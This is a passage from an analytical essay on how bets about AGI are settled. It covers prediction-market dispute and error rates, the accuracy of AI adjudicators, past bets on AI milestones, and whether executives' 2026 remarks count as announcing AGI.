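The rates differ by a factor of five, partly because the studies count different things and partly because Polymarket changed so much between them. Almost three quarters of the markets in Mahrous and Di Pietro's full sample date from 2026, and about 43% of the sample consists of bets on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down in a fifteen-minute window. An overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many such contracts Polymarket lists, which has nothing to do with AGI.

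Dispute rates varied by the type of evidence used to decide the outcome. Traders disputed 0.08% of markets decided by a price feed on the blockchain. The rate was 0.15% where the source was a sports official, 0.66% where traders had only the contract's own description to go on, and 1.01% where the researchers could identify no source. It was 1.64% for contracts on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a particular word. The highest rate, 3.79%, was for entertainment sources such as box-office trackers, but it comes from only 18 disputes in 475 markets.

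Some of these differences could reflect the subject of a contract instead of its source. But when Mahrous and Di Pietro adjusted for topic and date, the odds of a dispute were still about five times as high for contracts with no identifiable source as for those with a mechanical feed. In a comparison of disputed markets with similar undisputed ones, each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was also associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. At that rate, rules five grades harder would have nearly three times the odds, though the study can't show that simpler wording would have prevented the disputes.

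Wording is also a poor guide to which contracts will be disputed. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed contracts and 549 undisputed ones, and asked which were which. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from what happens later, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation. Two bettors could write clear terms for AGI in 2026 and still face a dispute in 2030 over a kind of system neither had imagined.

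Disputes are also much more common in heavily traded markets. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's data, disputed markets made up 0.31% of all markets but 8.6% of trading volume. People probably look harder for grounds to object when they have more to lose, and popular contracts may also cover more contentious subjects. Either way, buyers of a heavily traded AGI contract should expect an above-average risk of a dispute.

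### Why a dispute is not an error

Jia and colleagues don't test whether any verdict was wrong, although one of their figures looks like a count of errors. In an earlier part of their data, they find 2,358 disputed markets and report that 2,347 "wrong-case" markets had further trades within a day. They never define "wrong-case", but from the context it appears to mean the disputed markets. They do show that people keep trading after a dispute begins, typically within an hour. By then the event is often over, and the traders are betting on how the adjudicator will rule.

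Nechepurenko's figures for the newest software suggest that roughly 40% of challenges to proposed answers fail. Between August and November 2025, people challenged 144 of 55,132 proposed answers. In the settled cases, the proposed answer matched the final one 99.76% of the time in September, 99.83% in October and 99.90% in November. Including a single mismatch in August, that makes about 86 mismatches. An unchallenged proposal becomes the verdict, so a mismatch should mean that a challenge succeeded. If so, about 60% of the challenges changed the answer.

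A successful challenge usually means that the procedure worked. Someone proposed a wrong or premature answer, someone else objected, and the final verdict was right. A count of disputes therefore includes many errors that never affected a payout and many objections to correct answers.

But errors can also go unchallenged. Nearly a third of Mahrous and Di Pietro's markets never reached $1,000 in total trading, and with so little at stake, a trader who spots a mistake has little reason to put up a bond. None of the three counts includes a check of a random sample of unchallenged verdicts against independent evidence. If challengers caught only half of all wrong proposals in late 2025, another 86 would have become verdicts besides the 86 they corrected, an error rate of about 0.16%. If they caught nine in ten, the rate would be under 0.02%.

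Polymarket can also settle a disagreement before it becomes a formal dispute by clarifying a contract's rules after trading has begun. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, affecting 1,350 of 185,550 questions, or about 0.7%. Most appeared after the contract's software had requested an answer but before anybody had proposed one. The newer software sends that request when the contract is created, so this period covers most of a contract's life.

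Polymarket's policy is that a clarification should not change the basic intent of the question. But where the original wording was ambiguous, any clarification favours one reading, and traders who bought on the other reading lose money even though the verdict is formally correct. If a Polymarket contract asked whether AGI would exist by 2030, this could happen at any point over several years. A trader who bought yes because a system could do most office work might learn in 2028 that it also had to control a robot.

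### When two adjudicators disagree

If a question has a right answer and two adjudicators reach opposite verdicts on it, at least one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates. It can be much lower, because they may make the same mistakes.

Wen and colleagues compared UMA's verdicts with those of five language models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. The models could search the web, and the researchers asked each one three times and took its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1's answers matched UMA's verdicts most often, on 232 markets (90%). The lowest match rate among the five models was 71%.

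The study treats UMA's verdicts as correct, so DeepSeek's 27 disagreements with them look like mistakes by the model. Some could instead be mistakes by the voters. If all of them were, UMA would be wrong in about 10% of disputed markets. Since only about 0.3% of markets are disputed, this would add 0.03 percentage points to the overall error rate, or about one market in 3,000. The error rate in disputed markets could also be higher than 10%, because the models may have copied some of UMA's verdicts. The researchers told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but they could have come across later reports of it.

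Some disputes may have no right answer. The best-known example is a contract with over $200 million in trading volume on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called it a suit, while others said it wasn't one because the pieces didn't match or because he wore no tie. People proposed both answers and challenged both. UMA's token holders voted no, and the losing traders complained that a few large holders had too much control. UMA co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

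Everyone could see what Zelensky was wearing, but traders disagreed about what the word "suit" covers, as people do about "AGI". Better evidence wouldn't have helped, and even honest, careful voters would have had to pick one of two reasonable readings. The voters may still have had a financial motive, but a verdict can look corrupt to half the market even when nobody has done anything wrong, which makes real corruption harder to spot.

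### What AI adjudicators get wrong

Kota tested AI adjudicators on ordinary questions instead of disputed ones. He took 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market whose own staff decide the outcomes, and gave three language models the same ten search results for each. The best single model agreed with Kalshi 82.4% of the time. Combining the three models' answers, with more weight for the more confident ones, raised agreement only to 83.4%.

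If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But they tended to fail on the same questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases. When all three models agreed, they were right only 88% of the time, so a unanimous panel of AI models is weaker evidence than it seems. When they split two to one, the majority was right 58% of the time.

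Kota also let the models read each other's reasoning and change their answers. Accuracy fell seven points to 76%, which he attributes to confident models talking others out of correct answers. His figures don't really support this. The models changed 45 right answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to right ones, which nearly cancel out, so something else must explain most of the drop. The paper's text and tables also name different OpenAI models. This experiment doesn't show that discussion makes adjudicators worse.

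The direction of the errors matters more to a sceptic than the total. Kota gives one typical case of each of the four ways the models went wrong on their own, and in all four they answered no when Kalshi's verdict was yes. In one, the search results contained only forecasts of a stock index, and the models treated the lack of any report that it had passed 6,700 as evidence that it hadn't. In another, they found that a law would probably cut enough from Medicaid, but answered no because no source stated that it had passed. Four chosen examples don't establish a rate, but an adjudicator that says no unless it finds explicit proof would have a low α and a high β, which favours a sceptic offering long odds over the believer.

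These systems also do much better on some subjects than on others. Kota cites a test by Chainlink Labs, which develops oracle software, on 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket contracts. Its AI adjudicator matched 99.7% of Polymarket's verdicts on sports but only 84.3% of those on politics. Unless the AI and Polymarket made the same mistakes, at most 0.3% of Polymarket's sports verdicts were wrong. We can't draw a similar conclusion about politics, because nobody knows how many of the 15.7% of verdicts that didn't match were Polymarket's mistakes and how many were the AI's.

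### What this implies for AGI bets

A bet on AGI is much vaguer than most of the contracts behind these figures. A dispute rate of 0.3%, or an error rate derived from it, is therefore far too low for a bet with no criterion beyond whether AGI exists. The disputed markets are a better comparison, because if an impressive system appears before the deadline, somebody will almost certainly claim that it qualifies.

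The near-miss formula gives a way to use them. For the chance that the adjudicator rules yes after a near miss, 5% to 10% seems reasonable. The upper figure treats all 27 of DeepSeek's disagreements with UMA as UMA's mistakes and the lower figure about half of them, and both assume that mistakes are equally common in either direction. For the chance of a near miss, someone who expects AI progress to stall might say 20%, and someone who thinks one has already happened should say 100%. Then

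$$\alpha_{\text{low}} = 0.20 \times 0.05 = 1\%, \qquad \alpha_{\text{high}} = 1.00 \times 0.10 = 10\%$$

For a bet on whether "AGI" exists, with no more precise test, a false yes rate (α) between 1% and 10% is defensible. The weakest step in this estimate is applying a figure from disputes about sport, politics and cryptocurrency to a dispute about machine intelligence. α could be below 1% if the adjudicator demands strong proof, or far above 10% if the adjudicator already believes that current systems are AGI. Bettors can often find out what the adjudicator believes by asking in advance.

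If the terms instead name a published number and its source, errors in reading the result might fall to between 0.02% and 0.2%, judging by the estimates for unchallenged proposals. But all the rates in this section measure how often verdicts differ from the written rules or from another adjudicator's reading of them, not from what the bettors meant. The proxy gap therefore has to be added to α separately, and it may well be the larger part of α.

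A sceptic can safely offer odds of at most 9 to 1 if the false yes rate is 10%, and about 17 to 1 if it is 5.5%, the middle of the range. The 1,000 to 1 bet needed a rate of 0.08%. Terms that rely on a published number might just achieve that if the proxy gap were close to zero, but nothing in Polymarket's record suggests that a bet on the word "AGI" alone could.

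## What happened when bets on AI progress came due?

People have also bet on narrower AI achievements, and some of those bets are over. Three are well documented: a bet on a list of milestones, a bet on whether AI could draw what it was told to draw, and a pair of forecasts about a mathematics competition. The side that expected faster progress won all three. Three bets are too few to give an error rate, and these are not a random sample. People tend to write about bets that ended in an argument or an early concession, all three ran during the same years of rapid progress, and other bets, such as Marcus and Brundage's on ten tasks, are not due yet.

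### Seven milestones

In spring 2022, a LessWrong post gave a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both forecast AI progress, thought this was much too high and replied in April with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven milestones and bet that AI would reach no more than one of them by the deadline. Barnett later went through the list and explained what he thought he had got wrong.

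| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects | Guessing alone scores 25%, so 80% would not show great competence |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or one using $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | The existing trend would easily get there if it lasted another 3.5 years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
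| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with one attempt each | Incorrect programs could pass the test cases |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | The source he relied on may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably loads a dishwasher, unloads it and stacks the dishes at close to human speed | Probably still right |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

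Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against the sceptics' $500 that AI would reach at least two milestones by 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the same result by 1 January 2030, which implies a 75% probability. Barnett expected to lose the longer bet but took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

A third reader thought he had accepted the bet just by replying to the post, while Barnett took the reply as only an expression of interest. Another would-be bettor wanted to void the bet if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. OpenAI then revealed that it had spent months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it. When someone asked whether that counted as a slowdown, the person who had proposed the clause wasn't sure.

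The bet began to go badly for the sceptics within three months, when Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous best was 6.9%. Barnett then downloaded the dataset and read the problems. Until then he had relied on other people's descriptions, including the dataset's authors', and on hard examples from blogs. He found that many of the problems required only routine calculation, and that Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator, could do some of them. The 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so it was little guide to what larger models could do.

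Barnett concluded that MATH was "surprisingly easy", not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. He lowered his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which are the exact break-even points. An opponent offered to replace MATH with a dataset closer to what Barnett had thought MATH was. Barnett declined because he didn't know of a good one and didn't want to study the possible replacements.

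Barnett conceded in March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. He did not think he had formally lost yet, but he didn't look forward to "years of people declaring victory early". Besiroglu conceded that December, and both paid. One of the winners accepted the money and agreed to return it if the sceptics turned out to be right.

None of the seven milestones had clearly been reached when Barnett conceded. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% on every task. One reader thought a £900 million supercomputer planned by the British government would meet the billion-dollar milestone. The short version of the terms does mention hardware that would cost $1 billion, but Barnett replied that the detailed version referred to the cost of a single training run, and that buying an expensive machine was not enough.

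Later events suggest the right side got paid. AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the IMO in July 2025, and a system that can do that should also score over 90% on MATH if most MATH problems are routine. Those would be two milestones met before the earlier deadline. The MATH result could still have caused an argument, because the terms excluded any model that had seen the test problems in training, and readers disagreed about whether leading models had. In early 2025, more than a year after both sceptics had conceded, traders on the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still put their chance at 8%.

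As a bet on AGI, this one had a large proxy gap. Barnett chose tasks that he thought an AGI would find trivial. Failure at nearly all of them would have been good evidence that AGI had not arrived, but success at two of the seven is weak evidence that it has. A list like this therefore tends to produce a low β and a high α. After conceding, Barnett still put his median date for AI that would "radically transform the human condition" at 2047, down from around 2070. Helm-Burger said he was betting only on "frightening progress", so for him the verdict was presumably correct. The sceptics would have won the 2026 bet if it had required AI to transform the economy.

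### Five pictures

In June 2022 image generators could draw an astronaut, a fox and some lipstick, but if asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected researchers to fix this soon. A commenter called Vitor thought it would take something close to general intelligence, and they bet $100 on it. (Surge AI, a company whose staff rate the output of AI systems, later reported the stake as $3,000.)

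Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image generator available, with Alexander choosing which one that was:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting, set in a factory, of a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
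- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The generator would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced one or more images that were correct "in every particular". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would judge if the bettors disagreed. Some generators refused to draw people, so the images could show robots instead.

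Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had got the prompts for the cat, the llama and the basketball right. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because he thought Imagen would have drawn a better farmer if it hadn't also had to be a robot. Another Google model got two prompts right, but its only correct image for a third was its eleventh, one past the limit.

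Readers objected, so Surge AI's raters checked the Imagen pictures. Surge AI reported that no llama had a bell on its tail and that nobody in the basketball pictures was recognisably a farmer. The raters accepted only the cat, and Alexander agreed to wait until 2025. His claim had also been premature because the terms called for a test on a particular day, so an earlier success would not count.

Surge tested newer models in January 2024, and the best of them, DALL-E 3, passed two prompts. By then a separate forecasting question, on whether any AI would win the bet by the end of 2023, depended on Surge's ruling. Forecasters had put the chance of yes at 62%, and some were furious. Edwin Chen writes in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that the biggest problem with the farmer pictures was that most of the basketballs looked more orange than red, though he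 passed that prompt. He also found the cat prompt unclear about whether the man or the cat is wearing the hat, but his raters agreed that it was most likely the cat.

In December 2024 Alexander scored results from Google's Imagen 3 at three out of five, enough to win, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm it. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, an unofficial test, treats Chen as the official judge and raises concerns about how strict he is, although the terms had named Gwern. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT 4o got all five prompts right. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

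The terms were generous to the AI. If a generator draws a scene correctly with probability $r$, and each image is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of ten is correct is

$$1-(1-r)^{10}$$

For $r$ = 10%, that is about 65%. A generator with the same $r$ on every prompt would then have a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five and winning the bet. The extra attempts didn't affect the result, because 4o produced all five winning pictures at the first attempt.

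It is less clear that AI had mastered composition, which Alexander described as the subject of the bet. He gave 4o a harder prompt, asking for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. It got some of this wrong, so Vitor would have won if the test had been a prompt that hard. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won on the specific terms but disputes that the general problem is solved.

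### A gold medal in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. In February 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the IMOs from 2022 to 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

They staked credibility instead of money. Christiano measured it in bits, where gaining one bit doubles a forecaster's weight relative to the other. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain the amount on the left, and if it didn't, Christiano would gain the amount on the right:

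$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits}$$

Christiano later added that it would be reasonable to adjust their weights by less, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

The forecasts drew on the IMO Grand Challenge's rules for AI entrants, which required the AI's code to be public before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could lead to a verdict of "no" even if the technical ability existed. He stood by his forecast only as a claim that the ability would exist "by end of 2025".

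Traders disagreed about that phrase on Manifold, where *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader thought a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems if it had never seen them. Another thought the AI had to exist before the contest it was tested on, and bet 10,000 units of the site's play money on no. Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

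Before that contest, Christiano published much more detailed rules. The AI had to keep to the human time limits, and its makers had to choose the system before seeing the problems. They could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and he would trust an attempt made within a week of the contest unless there were clear signs that the company had adjusted the system after a failure. If Yudkowsky claimed victory with a later attempt, Christiano wrote, "we just weren't predicting the same event". He would have given that event about a 10% chance.

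Google and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores that July. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), each company's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the minimum for gold. The IMO's coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers and required them to agree. OpenAI announced its result straight after the closing ceremony, and Google waited until the following Monday at the IMO's request. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that extra time, hints or a choice among several attempts could make the same problems far easier, and he declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods nobody had disclosed in advance.

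Tao's warning could have mattered if OpenAI's result had been the only one, but Google's was officially graded. Christiano confirmed that the Manifold question should resolve yes. He had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved problem 6, which is usually the hardest.

Other questions about the same contest used different rules. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a LessWrong post, describes a bet that used Metaculus' criteria without the requirement for public code and named the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to settle any dispute. Google's result appears to meet those terms and those of *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, which required human time limits and a report within a month.

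A fourth question, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, excluded both winning models because the public could not use them before the contest. Some people then claimed to have got five solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older public model, by adding many intermediate steps. The question's creator defended his refusal to rule yes, citing an independent evaluation in which no public model came close to gold. He doubted that anyone could have devised the necessary prompts without knowing the solutions. He offered to pay everyone who had bet on yes double their missed winnings if the same prompts also got these models to gold or close to it in 2026.

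Polymarket asked whether "any AI" would win gold by the end of 2025, but the sources it named for settling the question were the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, another competition for AI. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows about $1 million in trading, with yes at 0.1 cents in the last trades listed. One trader bought 100 no contracts at 99.9 cents, risking $99.90 to gain 10 cents. That is a bet at 999 to 1 that the adjudicator would stick to the named sources, although two AI systems had reached a gold-medal score. For anyone who thought the contract was about what AI could do, a no verdict would be a false no, caused by the kind of obstacle Yudkowsky had complained about.

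Polymarket used the same rule for 2026. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows "yes" trading at 82 cents that June, though on only about $6,000 of volume. The price alone can't show whether traders expected an AI to satisfy the named sources this time or a more flexible adjudicator.

### Would different rules have changed the winner?

In all three cases, the loser had overestimated how hard the tasks were. Barnett hadn't read the problems in MATH, Vitor thought making the pictures would need something like general intelligence, and Christiano said he had made the classic mistake of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in his own field. No adjudicator could have corrected these mistakes. The final verdicts seem to have followed the written terms. When a verdict differed from what a bettor had in mind, the cause was usually a gap between the proxy in the terms and what the bettor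 meant to test.

Yudkowsky won on the mathematics forecasts because Christiano counted a private system. If a clause had required the code to be public, Yudkowsky would have lost.

In the image bet, the choice of judge affected when Alexander won, but not whether he won. He would have declared himself the winner in September 2022, while Surge's raters still judged that he hadn't won in January 2024. The result therefore depended on the judge for at least sixteen months. By the actual deadline, the pictures were good enough to satisfy a strict judge. If the deadline had been the end of 2023, Alexander would have won by his own ruling and lost by Surge's.

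A judge's strictness therefore decides a bet when the deadline falls after a lenient judge would say yes but before a strict one would. For AGI, that period has already begun, since Chen and colleagues said in early 2026 that AGI had arrived, and nobody knows when it will end. Many AGI bets made now could come due during it.

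## Can a company's announcement settle the bet?

Bettors who don't want to depend on how strict a judge is can let a company decide. The main real-money contracts on AGI pay out on yes if a company says it has achieved AGI, and nobody has to check whether the claim is true. This rule can still be hard to apply, even though a company's statements are public and dated. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said things that might or might not count.

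### What the contracts say

Polymarket's contract covers only OpenAI and runs to the end of 2026. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rules, under which the verdict is yes if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company" announces by then that OpenAI has created AGI. The main evidence is official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. ClearMarket gives the contract a C for clarity, partly because the rules don't say which source takes priority if the two conflict.

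Kalshi has two contracts that depend on a company's announcement, and Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, shows terms for both. The first, which Solflare lists as *When will any company achieve AGI?*, runs to the end of 2030. A company must officially announce, after Kalshi issued the contract, that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Descriptions such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. The company can be private if at least two of the business news sources on Kalshi's list have covered its finances or profile.

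The second contract, in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, has a one-sentence rule. It resolves to yes if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI. OpenAI is the only source used to settle it, and Solflare's copy has none of the broader contract's exclusions. Because a wallet's copy may be abridged, a trader should check Kalshi's own terms before relying on that difference.

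None of these texts defines AGI. A company can use its own definition, or none, and still produce a yes.

### Did Greg Brockman announce AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for reporters, its president, Greg Brockman, said that in a few years people would look back and date AGI's creation to about now, and perhaps to this model. ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* reports that someone asked him directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes his answer, "For me personally, I do think we're there". According to Axios, he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

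A trader holding yes on Polymarket has a reasonable case. OpenAI's president, speaking at the company's press briefing, is surely an official representative. He said "We're there" in answer to a question about OpenAI, though the words could also mean that the world has reached AGI. Polymarket's rule doesn't require a written statement or any particular words. Some journalists also treated his remarks as a claim that AGI had arrived. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reads them as saying that Astra qualifies, and Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the claim to OpenAI itself.

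A trader holding "no" can reply that Brockman was giving his own opinion, since he said "personally". Axios also reports that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition, which would be odd if OpenAI had just announced that it does. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing term. It would be strange for OpenAI to then announce that it had achieved AGI.

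"No" seems the slightly better reading of Polymarket's wording. "Announces" suggests that the company commits itself to a claim, and Brockman took care to speak only for himself. But careful readers with no money at stake could disagree, so the contract is ambiguous by the test given earlier.

Kalshi's broader contract is clearer because it requires an official announcement and an explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI. Brockman's quoted words don't include one. The Axios reporter used the word "reached" to summarize his view. Someone could argue that "we're there" is explicit enough as an answer to a direct question, but it still isn't official if he was speaking personally. Kalshi's narrower contract probably gives the same result, because OpenAI is the only source and its launch materials make no such claim.

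A small change in wording would have reversed the answer. *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, a play-money question on Manifold, was to resolve yes if OpenAI or a top executive, such as Altman or Brockman, claimed to have achieved AGI.

| Contract | Who must speak | What they must do | Would Brockman's remarks count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI, by end of 2026 | OpenAI or an official representative | Announce that OpenAI has created AGI | Arguable, probably no |
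| Kalshi, any company, by end of 2030 | The company, officially | State explicitly that it has achieved AGI | No |
| Kalshi, OpenAI, by end of 2029 | OpenAI | Announce that it has attained AGI | Probably no |
| Manifold, OpenAI, during 2025 | OpenAI or a top executive | Claim to have achieved AGI | Almost certainly yes, had he made them in 2025 |

### Did Jensen Huang?

Three days after the briefing, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he gave the credit to Astra. His statement is blunter than anything Brockman said, but it shouldn't count under any of these contracts. Huang doesn't represent OpenAI, so the two OpenAI contracts exclude him. Nvidia is a company under Kalshi's broader contract, but the terms require a company to announce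 its own achievement. The best argument for yes is too broad. It holds that Nvidia helped to develop Astra because OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, but the same reasoning would let the company that supplied the power announce AGI.

An earlier remark by Huang comes closer to Kalshi's wording. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a successful technology company. Sherwood News quotes his reply: "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." The reply has a first-person subject, a verb from Kalshi's list and the required term, so a program that searched for phrases might accept it. But Huang's example was an app, built by Anthropic's model Claude, that billions of people might use briefly before the business failed, so "we" can hardly have meant Nvidia. Even a rule that lists approved verbs needs an adjudicator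 who reads the surrounding conversation.

Huang also benefits if people believe him, because AI companies would buy more of Nvidia's chips. In his September post, he promised that 400,000 more were coming. On the same day, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. TechSpot reports that Huang had recently called AGI a senseless milestone for the industry.

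Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang deleted an earlier version of the post, which gave the number of chips used to train Astra as 300,000. A company could delete a claim of AGI just as quickly. The copied rules don't cover that case, but read literally, they would still produce a yes because the company made the announcement before the deadline.

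### What the contracts did in September

Before Astra, traders thought an announcement in 2026 was unlikely. In late 2025, The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would make one in 2026. Kalshi's price was 15 cents in April 2026. Polymarket's was 12 cents on 3 June, and traders had by then exchanged only about $78,000 on the contract.

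On 7 September, the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) advertised odds on what OpenAI would announce before 2027, which suggests that the Polymarket contract was still trading four days after Brockman's briefing. No later price has turned up, nor has any proposed verdict, dispute or clarification on either exchange. It is also unclear whether the contracts are still open.

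Polymarket and Kalshi could reach opposite verdicts on the same remarks. On Polymarket, only approved proposers can submit an answer, and a dispute can end in a vote of token holders. Kalshi decides the outcome itself, and its *Rulebook* (2024) provides for an Outcome Review Committee.

A trader could have lost money on Brockman's remarks without changing their mind about AI at all. Suppose someone bought no on Polymarket in June for 88 cents. After the briefing, they see a 30% chance that the adjudicator will count what Brockman said. If it doesn't, they see a 10% chance that OpenAI will make a clearer announcement before the end of the year. The probability of a yes verdict is then

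$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.10 = 37\%$$

so the contract is worth 63 cents to them, a loss of 25 cents. Most of that loss comes from doubt about the word "announces".

### How money can change what a company announces

OpenAI also once had a contractual reason to claim it had built AGI. Under its earlier agreement with Microsoft, its main investor, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. Declaring AGI could therefore have freed OpenAI from some of its obligations.

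Traders raised this problem in the comments on *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, another Manifold question. One argued that a hint of AGI shouldn't count if executives made it only to get out of a contract. Another complained that the wording allowed a yes in that case, even if the consensus was that OpenAI had not achieved AGI. That would be a false yes for anyone who had meant to bet on the technology.

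But money could also delay a declaration. One trader on the 2025 Manifold question cited a report that OpenAI needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI, and concluded that a declaration was years away. Another replied that OpenAI only had to claim AGI for the question to resolve yes. The profit condition limited what OpenAI could do under its agreement with Microsoft, but it didn't stop an executive from making a claim that settled the bet. A third trader, on the other question, expected OpenAI to say nothing until it had finished its corporate restructuring.

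In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. The panel made a premature declaration less attractive, as a simple model shows. Let $S$ be what OpenAI would save if a declaration took effect, $v$ the probability that it would take effect, and $C$ the cost of making it, such as lost credibility or a quarrel with Microsoft. OpenAI gains by declaring if

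$$vS > C$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $S$ is $10 billion and $C$ is $2 billion. If OpenAI's own board decides, $v$ is 1 and the company gains $8 billion by declaring AGI, whether or not it has it. If a panel decides, and there is a 10% chance that it would accept a premature claim, the expected saving falls to $1 billion, which is less than $C$, so OpenAI does better to wait.

In the same model, OpenAI can have a reason to stay silent about a real AGI. If a quarrel with Microsoft would cost OpenAI $12 billion, declaring AGI would leave the company worse off even if the declaration were true and certain to take effect. A bet that relied on the announcement would then end in a false no.

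Polymarket's rule requires only an announcement, so the verdict could be yes even if the expert panel later rejected the claim.

In April 2026 the companies revised their agreement again, so that OpenAI's payments no longer depended on its technical progress. *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) describes this as the end of the AGI agreement. In the model, $S$ fell to zero. Brockman therefore could not have been trying to end those payments when he spoke in September.

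The revision may nevertheless have made casual claims more likely. Executives had a reason to be careful with the word "AGI" while it had legal consequences, and a remark such as "we're there" became much less risky once it had none. ynet observes that OpenAI was now willing to use a word it had avoided for years. The timing fits this explanation, but Astra's abilities could explain the change just as well, as could competition from Anthropic, which had released new models a few days earlier.

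The bets probably have little influence on what companies say. A market with $78,000 in total trading is tiny compared with the value of a successful product launch. It could still matter to an employee who knows an announcement is coming, though Kalshi bars people with inside information from trading.

### Easy to apply, far from AGI

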